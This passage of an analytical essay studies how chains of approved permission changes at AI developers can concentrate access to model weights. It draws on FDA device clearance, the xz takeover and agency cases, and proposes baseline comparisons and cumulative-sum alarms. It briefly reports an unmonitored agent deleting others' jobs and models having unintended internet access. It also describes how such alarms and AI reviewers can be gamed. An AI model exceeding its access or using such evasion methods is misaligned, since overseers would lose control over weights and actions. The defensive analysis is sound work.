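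The case also shows that requiring review can delay a safety fix. One software flaw could let a pump's battery run out without warning. BD had prepared a fix, but it too needed clearance and was part of the application that BD withdrew, so the flaw stayed in pumps that hospitals were using. BD later linked this flaw and one other to 24 possible serious injuries and no deaths, during a period when the pumps delivered about 2.7 billion infusions. A company that lets changes pile up may have to account for all of them before it can make an urgent repair.

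### Approving a range of changes in advance

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, which Congress added in 2022, a device maker can ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. If the FDA agrees, the maker can carry out the changes in the plan without applying again, even if they would normally need a new clearance.

These plans suit devices that use AI, because their makers often want to retrain a model on new data. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the maker intends. The second sets out how the maker will develop and test them, including what data it will use and how it will retrain the model and measure performance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.

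A plan that approves a range of changes in advance prevents drift only if its limits stay fixed. A hypothetical program that looks for skin cancer in photographs catches 90% of cancers in a standard test. If the plan lets the maker retrain it at any time, provided that each new version still catches at least 90%, the number of updates doesn't matter. If the plan instead lets each version be up to one percentage point worse than the one before, ten updates could bring the figure down to 80%.

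If another maker uses such a device as a predicate, the law also requires it to rely on the version the FDA reviewed, not one changed under the plan. This stops changes that the FDA never individually reviewed from starting a new chain.

However, the reviewed version may have little evidence behind it. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that nearly all AI devices reached the US market through 510(k), many with little or no clinical evaluation. A plan can keep such a device close to its reviewed version even if no one knows how well that version worked in patients.

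### Evidence for and against incremental clearance

Most devices that the FDA reviews go through 510(k), so the recalls that critics often cite don't by themselves show that this route is riskier. From 2003 to 2007, the FDA reviewed about 13,500 submissions under 510(k) and only 217 original applications for premarket approval. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of earlier research, reports that 80 of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009, or 71%, involved devices cleared through 510(k). That share is lower than you'd expect from the submission numbers if the two routes produced equally risky devices.

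Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, took account of this by comparing recall rates among 28,556 devices. Devices with premarket approval were recalled at 2.7 times the rate of the others, and had high-risk recalls at 7.3 times the rate. Premarket approval is the stricter review and handles devices such as heart implants, which are more dangerous when they fail, so the higher rates don't mean that the review made devices worse. The comparison can't show how the same device would have done under the other route.

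Most cleared devices are never recalled. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* found that makers recalled about 11% of 48,376 devices cleared between 2008 and 2023. The Institute of Medicine committee that assessed the 510(k) process for the FDA didn't believe there was a public health crisis. It noted that the process was cheaper and faster, and that long use of the older devices gave some confidence in them. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, are fairly critical of the system but think laboratory testing usually deals with small amounts of creep.

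But the committee also recommended replacing 510(k), because it concluded that the process can't become a real test of safety as long as a device only has to match any earlier one. It also found the available data too poor to judge confidently whether cleared devices were safe, so the lack of a visible crisis is less reassuring than it seems.

Research on surgical mesh, which surgeons use to support weak tissue, shows how much can rest on a few early decisions. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. None had clinical data in the FDA's public summaries, and for six of them the summary was missing altogether. (The FDA may have seen evidence that it didn't publish.)

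None of these recall figures separates devices at the end of a long chain from devices that closely resemble something tested in patients. The figures describe 510(k) as a whole, so they provide little evidence of how much harm drift causes. The hip implant shows that a long chain can end badly, but researchers chose that case because it had gone wrong.

### What carries over to access rules

California's SB 53 has no rule for adding edits together, but an AI developer could adopt the FDA's cumulative rule almost unchanged. It would keep a copy of the last set of access rules that senior staff had approved as a whole. For each proposed edit, it would compare that copy with the rules as they would stand after the edit, including every change made since the approval. Permission files are easier to keep than old medical devices, so the developer could go further than the FDA and also compare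 each proposal with the first approved version.

The FDA's treatment of improvements would be particularly useful for spotting concentrated access. A rule covering every important change, for better or worse, would send a gradual loss of approvers to a reviewer, whereas a rule limited to changes that worsen security could miss it.

Pre-approved ranges could make the work manageable. Larkfield could have decided in advance that teams were free to change their own permissions as long as the official list stayed between eight and fifteen names and copying the weights always took at least two people. Changes A and B would have gone ahead, and change C would have needed a new decision. The lower limit on names is meant to catch access becoming concentrated in a few people, which an upper limit alone would miss.

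Medical-device makers have an outside regulator, but no agency clears changes to an AI developer's internal permissions. The developer would therefore set the threshold, decide whether it had been reached, and bear the losses from stopping work. Even with a regulator, BD put off acting on its experts' conclusion. A developer could give the decision to people who don't depend on the teams that want the change, but those people would still work for the company.

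A 54-day review is tolerable for a hip implant, but it would also be too slow for infrastructure like OpenAI's, which changed several times a day. A developer would need software to make most of the comparisons, and could ask people to review only the changes that fell outside the approved range.

Finally, medical devices leave evidence when they fail. Surgeons in Australia and Britain reported repeat operations to national registries, which revealed the problem with the ASR hip after the FDA had missed it in its comparison. But if an engineer could copy a model's weights single-handedly and never does, there is no incident to report.

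## What the cases share, and how to flag a drift toward concentrated access

The table compares the invented developer Larkfield with the real cases. It leaves out the experiments on reviewers because nobody in them gained access to anything.

| Case | Who approved | What approvers saw | Spread or concentrated | Planned? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield (invented) | An author and two reviewers each time | One edit at a time | Both | No | It didn't |
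| Anthropic's security policy | Anthropic's board | Not public; readers often get a comparison with the previous version | No known change in access; promises about insiders narrowed | Each edit, but probably not the series | Outside readers compared versions |
| Anthropic's contractors | Not known | Not known | Spread to about 50,000 people | Apparently not | Unclear |
| Anthropic's unmonitored agent | Not known | Not known | One employee's agents ran unobserved | No | The agent deleted other people's jobs |
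| xz | Collin, and Google for the tests | Useful patches and plausible requests | From one person to two, either able to act alone | Probably, by the attacker | An outside engineer noticed slow logins |
| Treasury payment systems | System managers and security officers | A separate request for each system | Concentrated, mainly in one person | The broad access, but not the permission to change data | Staff corrected the permission; later audits gave the details |
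| Social Security records | A new acting head; others not named | A broad request backed by an executive order | Concentrated in a team of eleven | The main grant | A lawsuit, and the government's corrections |
| Metal hip implant | FDA reviewers | New sizes beside seven earlier devices | Not about access | No | Registries recorded repeat operations |

### Problems that recur

In most of these cases, the approvers could see the request but not what it would add up to. Google's staff saw a maintainer asking them to stop testing one feature, and the FDA saw a request to add some cup sizes. Looking harder at each request might have helped a little, but the approvers mainly lacked information about what had come before. The experiments on shifting standards therefore explain only part of the problem.

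Records were often accurate but incomplete. Larkfield's list of twelve names was correct, and Collin was right that nobody else could use his server, so anyone who checked either record would have been reassured.

As far as the public accounts show, regular reviews of permissions found very little. Treasury staff did correct Elez's permission to change data within about a day, which may have been a check working. The clearest success was at BD, where experts noticed that years of changes to its infusion pumps had added up, though managers put off acting.

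### Where the cases differ

Of these cases, only xz and the hip implant involved gradual change over a long series of steps. The contractors' filters were missing from the first day, most of the narrowing of Anthropic's policy happened in one edit, and senior officials granted the main access at the Social Security Administration.

No single remedy would have worked in every case. Comparing the contractors' settings with an earlier copy would have shown no change. Collin knew he was sharing control of xz, but he was wrong about the person he shared it with. At the Social Security Administration, a better report on who had access would have gone to leaders who wanted the team to have that access.

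The cases also aren't a representative sample, because most became public after a failure or a lawsuit. A developer that wants to know about access nobody has misused has to look for it.

### Comparing effective permissions with a baseline

The most direct method is to compare what people can do now with what senior staff originally agreed they should be able to do. A developer would start by listing its restricted actions, such as copying the weights or turning off a filter, and approving rules for who may take them. Every month or so, a program would work out everyone's effective permissions under the approved rules and the current ones, then list every difference, including permissions that people had lost.

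The list can be short if the program reports only the smallest groups. After Larkfield's five changes, it would report four new groups: each of the three senior engineers alone, and the other two engineers together. Every other new combination contains one of these four.

This comparison is easy to compute, but the results take time to review. If 400 permissions changed in a year and each took ten minutes to check, the review would take about 67 hours. Reviewers would spend most of that time confirming that colleagues had done nothing wrong, and could easily start skimming. Limiting the comparison to a handful of restricted actions would cut the work a lot, but might leave out an action that turns out to matter.

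The method also depends on a good baseline. To avoid repeating the contractors' case, the developer should approve the rules together with a plain statement of intent, such as "only vetted staff may use the model without filters" or "copying the weights always takes at least two people". The program can then check the first version of the rules against that statement too.

### Tracking the smallest sufficient group

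Whenever someone proposes a change, a developer could also calculate the smallest sufficient group for each restricted action. If the change would reduce any of these groups below an agreed minimum size, the developer would not apply it until senior staff had decided whether to allow it. At Larkfield, a minimum of two would have stopped the change that let a single engineer publish urgent fixes. The minimum is easy to explain to a board and doesn't need constant revision as the company grows.

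But it misses some important changes, including the takeover of xz, during which it stayed at 1. To catch those, the program should repeat the calculation without certain people, such as Collin.

The same variation gives an earlier warning at Larkfield. At the start, no group of people outside the twelve on the official list could copy the weights, however large the group. After Change B, which let the evaluation team approve its own job edits, two people outside the list could. A manager might accept a fall from 3 to 2 in the ordinary measure, but would probably want to know that copying the weights no longer required anyone on the list.

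Neither version accounts for pressure on approvers from their superiors, so a developer should also record why approvers leave their posts. A person has to ask them, because the program can't judge whether someone resigned in protest.

### Counting lost controls

Some changes give nobody a new way to copy the weights, as when Larkfield's alerts stopped covering one account. A loss of approvers can also go unnoticed, because the size of the smallest sufficient group may not change. If a company goes from twelve approvers to three but still requires three people to agree, the smallest sufficient group is still three.

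A developer can catch such losses by keeping a register of the controls around each restricted action (approvers, logs, alerts and periodic reviews) and comparing it with an approved version. The register should show what each control covers, because a change can weaken a control without removing it, as happened with Larkfield's alert. Someone has to keep the register up to date, and the comparison will produce some unnecessary warnings, for instance when one good alert replaces two bad ones.

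A control can also be listed on the register but not work. thezvi quotes Anthropic's admission that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. The developer therefore has to test controls as well as count them, for example by sending a harmless file the size of the weights along a forbidden route to see whether it triggers an alert.

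Anthropic's non-binding 2024 plans included decoys, such as fake model weights, which should reveal an intruder looking for something to steal. They would be less useful against Larkfield's engineers, who already know where the real weights are and have approved access to them.

Companies sometimes have good reasons to drop a control. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the principles it sets for Claude, after the check found nothing that other reviews weren't already catching. It later checked another sample and also found nothing. This was a sensible way to retire a check, and Anthropic disclosed it publicly. Security alerts are harder to judge by what they have caught, because an alert for a rare theft can be worth keeping even if it doesn't go off for years.

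### Expiry dates and conditions

Expiry dates limit drift without requiring anyone to detect it. If Larkfield's permission to publish urgent fixes had expired after 30 days, it would still have covered the release that prompted it. The main drawback is that a permission can run out at a bad moment and interrupt work, which encourages people to ask for longer permissions and renew them automatically.

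Expiry can also make concentration worse. If membership of the approvers' list expires and busy people forget to renew, the list shrinks without anyone deciding to shorten it. A temporary ban on contractors has a similar problem, since access loosens without a decision when the ban ends. A developer should set expiry dates on permissions for restricted actions, but require a replacement before an approver's term ends.

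An expiry date is a crude way to end an approval, because the reason for the approval may disappear much sooner. When OpenAI accepts the remaining risk from a model under its governance framework, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate them. A developer could do the same for permissions. Larkfield's reviewers let the evaluation account read the weights because editing its jobs required three of the twelve people on the list. If they had recorded that requirement as a condition of the approval, change B would have violated it, and software could have sent the approval back to them for review that day.

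This would only work for conditions that the reviewers thought of. They would also have to avoid writing so many conditions that every approval came back for review every week.

### A limit on total loosening

A company can also limit how much its rules may loosen before someone reviews them as a whole. It scores each loosening and adds up the scores since the last full review. Once the total reaches the limit, teams can't loosen the rules further until the review is finished. The FDA has a similar cumulative rule for modified devices, but it relies on a judgement about significance instead of a number.

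A full review can take a lot of time and work. In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments in which it trains its production models for about a month. By then, its teams were making environments faster than its systems could check them. Staff rebuilt the review process, and every environment they fixed needed new certification before the company could use it again. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and misconfigurations.

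The review covered training environments, not access rules, so we can't infer much from the 10% figure about how many permissions a similar review would flag. But the example shows that a frontier developer can stop changing an important system for a month, and that reviewing what is already in use can turn up many issues.

A limit would create some bad incentives too. Teams might hurry changes through just before the total reaches it, or describe a loosening as routine maintenance. And a company that knows a review will take a month has a strong reason to raise the limit.

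### A cumulative-sum alarm

A running total eventually reaches any limit, even if every change is trivial. Statisticians have a standard way to deal with this, the cumulative sum, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for monitoring industrial production. It forgives a small amount at each step and adds up the rest:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the score of change t, and k is the allowance, or the amount of loosening the company considers normal for one change. S starts at 0 and can't fall below it. The company raises an alarm when S passes a chosen threshold.

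Suppose Larkfield gives a change 1 point if it adds a route to the weights or weakens a periodic check, 2 if it removes an alert or cuts the smallest sufficient group from three people to two, and 3 if it lets someone act alone. Larkfield sets k at 0.5 and the threshold at 4.

| Change | Score | Calculation | S | Plain total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: service account can read the weights | 1 | 0 + 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
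| B: evaluation team approves its own job edits | 2 | 0.5 + 2 − 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| C: three engineers can skip advance review | 3 | 2 + 3 − 0.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| D: alerts no longer cover the account | 2 | 4.5 + 2 − 0.5 | 6 | 8 |
| E: team lead confirms their own permissions | 1 | 6 + 1 − 0.5 | 6.5 | 9 |

No single change reaches 4, so a rule that sent only individual changes of 4 or more to senior staff would never apply. The running total passes 4 at change C, when someone acting alone can first copy the weights. If Larkfield calculates the total before applying each change, it can stop C.

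The allowance can also hide a steady drift. If every change scores 0.5, the formula adds 0.5 and then subtracts it, so S is still 0 after 100 changes, even though their scores total 50. Someone could do this deliberately to loosen the rules without setting off the alarm, and ordinary work could do it by accident. A fixed baseline is still needed because it compares the first state directly with the hundredth, with no allowance for the steps in between.

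Larkfield should also count only edits that affect who can copy the weights or that alter the controls around them. If it scored every infrastructure edit, most would score 0, and each of those would take 0.5 off the sum. Five such edits between each of the changes above would return S to 0 each time. S would peak at 2.5, at change C, and the alarm would never sound.

Improvements cause a similar problem if they earn negative scores. Suppose Larkfield removed six names from its official list and gave itself −3 for reducing the number of people with access. That would cancel the 3 points for change C, though three engineers could still copy the weights on their own. Removing the names might even deserve a positive score for concentration. It would be safer to keep separate sums for spread and concentration, and to subtract points only when a change undoes the loosening that added them.

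### False alarms from growth

Growing companies give more people access for good reasons, and some measures wrongly flag this as drift. If Larkfield doubled its official list from 12 people to 24, the number of groups of three who could together get a copy of the weights out would rise from 220 to 2,024. An alarm based on that count would go off, even though copying the weights would still take three people.

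Percentages have the opposite problem. If a company grows from 100 staff to 1,000, three people who can each copy the weights alone go from 3% of staff to 0.3%. The percentage improves, but the same three people can still copy the weights. A developer should measure concentration in absolute numbers.

Growth also means more changes, and so more chances for a false alarm. Suppose harmless changes score 0 half the time and 1 the other half because the scoring is imprecise. With k at 0.5, the sum then rises or falls by 0.5 at a time and passes 4 about once every 90 changes. (It has to climb nine steps from 0 to 4.5, which takes this kind of random walk an average of 9 × 10 changes.) A company that made 30 relevant changes a year would get a false alarm roughly every three years. If it grew and made 180 a year, it would get about two false alarms a year.

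Two false alarms a year seem tolerable if each takes a day to resolve, but not if each starts a month-long freeze. Larkfield could raise k to 0.75 to make false alarms far rarer, but then the sum would be 3.75 after change C and would not pass 4 until D. By then, three engineers could already copy the weights, and the alerts would no longer cover the account they used.

### Who sets the scores and the baseline

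The method depends on the scores, and slightly optimistic scoring is enough to defeat it. If someone scored Larkfield's changes 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, the sum would end at 3.5 and never pass the threshold, yet none of those scores would look dishonest. The people who know a change best are usually the ones who want it, so they're likely to see it as less serious than it is.

Software should set most scores by fixed rules, such as 3 points for any change that lets a person acting alone copy the weights. People could raise a score but not lower it. Fixed rules would work less well for changes like E, since a program may not detect that a team lead is now checking their own permissions.

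Developers will also face pressure to move the threshold. thezvi expects that if an AI company's model technically crossed one of its risk thresholds but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He accepts that rules sometimes need to become more lenient, but wants a much stronger justification when the change responds to a pending event. He was writing about dangerous abilities in models, but developers would be just as tempted to move a threshold for access. They could at least require that a new threshold apply only after staff have dealt with any open alarm under the old one.

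After a full review, it makes sense to approve the current rules as a new baseline and reset the sum to 0, because old changes would otherwise keep setting off the alarm. But resetting on a schedule, without a review, would let drift go undetected. If A and B fell in Larkfield's first quarter, C in the second and the others in the third, and the sum were reset each quarter, the sum would never rise above 2.5.

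Small changes can add up even when each one is properly reviewed, as with the heated pad. Reviewers who accept 4.5 points of loosening ten times have accepted 45 points in total, so they should have to explain why they would accept the whole change from the first baseline today.

### Reviewers outside the group that gains

A developer can require that nobody who gains from a change approves it, scores it or resets the baseline. The same program that works out effective permissions can enforce this rule, because it identifies who would gain. At Larkfield, the rule would have kept the three senior engineers from reviewing change C and the team lead from reviewing change E.

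Outsiders usually know less about the work, though, and may approve everything, as Larkfield's central administrator did. It would help to show them the result of a change in plain language ("these three people could now copy the weights alone"), not just a few lines of code. They would also need enough authority to refuse, and jobs that don't depend on the team that wants the change.

Ordinary employees can also be useful reviewers, since they may be the first to notice that they can do something they shouldn't. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with more reporting channels and a way to ask informally about possible violations. Being able to ask informally could be important, because an engineer who finds an unexpected route to the weights may not know whether it breaks any rule.

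An AI model could read far more permission files than a person could. Before publishing its August risk report, Anthropic gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes and began with a disclosure of the model's own conflict of interest. It called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic published that criticism.

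That's encouraging, but the company chose what the model could read and could have withheld the result. Anyone who can change an AI reviewer's instructions, or the records it receives, can influence its conclusions. A developer that relied on an AI reviewer to approve access changes would have to count those people when working out the smallest sufficient group.

Outside evaluators would be more independent. Anthropic says it has committed to embedding some in the company, with more access to models and internal information than evaluators usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support this, including who would pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence. To detect drift, the evaluators would need to see permission settings from more than one date, or run the comparison themselves.

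### What Anthropic plans to monitor

Anthropic's main relevant goal is to reach an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027. It would keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. The date matters because Anthropic thinks its models could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

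The public description of the goal doesn't mention comparing permissions over time, but Anthropic leaves some details out of the public roadmap, so the omission doesn't tell us much. If the records include every change to a permission, staff could reconstruct who was able to copy the weights on any past date, which would make a baseline comparison fairly easy. But a search for worrying behaviour could miss an engineer who has gained too much access through approved changes and uses it only for normal work.

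Records also help only if someone reads them. thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs without the company noticing at the time. Anthropic has explained that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterward. Using AI to analyze all the records should improve on this, provided the analysis covers the most powerful staff.

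Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt controls on chief executives, but doesn't include them in its own plan. These controls would also cover a company's "most privileged technical employees", who may well run the logging system. thezvi thinks that meeting all of Anthropic's goals for this stage would not address concentration of power. I'd put it less strongly, because monitoring that executives couldn't switch off would make it harder for a few people to misuse a model in secret, though it wouldn't stop them from using one openly with the company's approval.

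Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists other projects the company considered. One would have built models of normal activity to flag unusual behaviour by users and services, and would have adapted the flags as working patterns changed. Adapting them would reduce false alarms in a growing company, but it could also miss drift, because a system that keeps updating its baseline makes something like a step comparison. Another project would have tested a setup in which everyone, including researchers, used models through an interface and never handled the raw weights. That could remove many ways to copy the weights, though someone would still have to run the interface. Anthropic did not list either project among the two it began.

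Anthropic's 2024 plans came closer to a baseline comparison. The company intended to define internal standards for its cloud systems, audit them regularly and promptly fix any gaps. Whether this would catch concentrated access depends on what the standards cover. A standard that only limited how many people had access could be fully met even if three people could each copy the weights alone.

### OpenAI's published controls

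OpenAI lists encryption, continuous monitoring, approval by several people and detailed logging among its protections for unreleased weights. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes the approval as a condition for granting access. Someone who needed two colleagues' approval to get access may not need any further approval to copy the weights, so it is important to know what people can do once they have access.

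At OpenAI, each role's policy determines whether a request needs several approvers, so an edit to the policy could remove that requirement for everyone who asks afterwards. Their requests would still follow the rules, so someone looking for drift should pay more attention to policy edits than to individual requests.

OpenAI's framework refers to SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which outside auditors test whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. But the auditors test controls that the company has described, and a control can keep working while the company changes whom it applies to.

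After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reduced standing privileges in its research environments and began improving its security logs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a new monitoring system for its models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it writes each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

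The system monitors models rather than staff permissions, but its rule for serious alarms would suit both. The safety, security and research teams get an urgent alert and have 30 minutes to establish that it's false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A developer could suspend a change to its access rules whenever nobody could explain an alarm in time, though a day might be more realistic than half an hour. Under such a rule, BD's managers would have had to stop selling the pumps while they argued with their experts. Checking permissions would also add far less than 20% overhead, since it means analysing text files rather than every word a model produces.

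### RAND's recommendations and NIST's controls

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the research organisation RAND, gives the most detailed public advice on protecting weights. It recommends keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems, authorising fewer people to access them and setting up programmes against insider threats. It also defines five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for AI that can automate research.

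Reducing the number of authorised people, as with Anthropic's cut in accounts, protects against insiders only if those who remain still need someone else's agreement. The insider-threat measures that Nevo and colleagues recommend should help with this, but their main recommendations don't include comparing current permissions with an earlier approved version.

The security control catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Special Publication 800-53, comes closer. It is mandatory for most US federal systems, and many private companies use it voluntarily. It requires organisations to review accounts and privileges at intervals they choose and remove any that people no longer need. This directly remedies privilege creep. But at Larkfield, every engineer needed the permissions they held, so a reviewer could have approved them all.

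NIST's catalogue also has controls for changes to a system. Under these, an organisation keeps a documented baseline configuration, considers the security impact of each proposed change, and identifies and approves any deviations from its chosen settings. A developer could build a good check for drift on this comparison over time. However, the organisation is supposed to update the baseline as the system changes. The comparison also covers only settings, not what people can do once all the settings combine.

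None of these documents clearly requires a developer to compare effective permissions with a fixed earlier version. A company could conscientiously follow RAND's main recommendations and NIST's review controls and still approve all five of Larkfield's changes.
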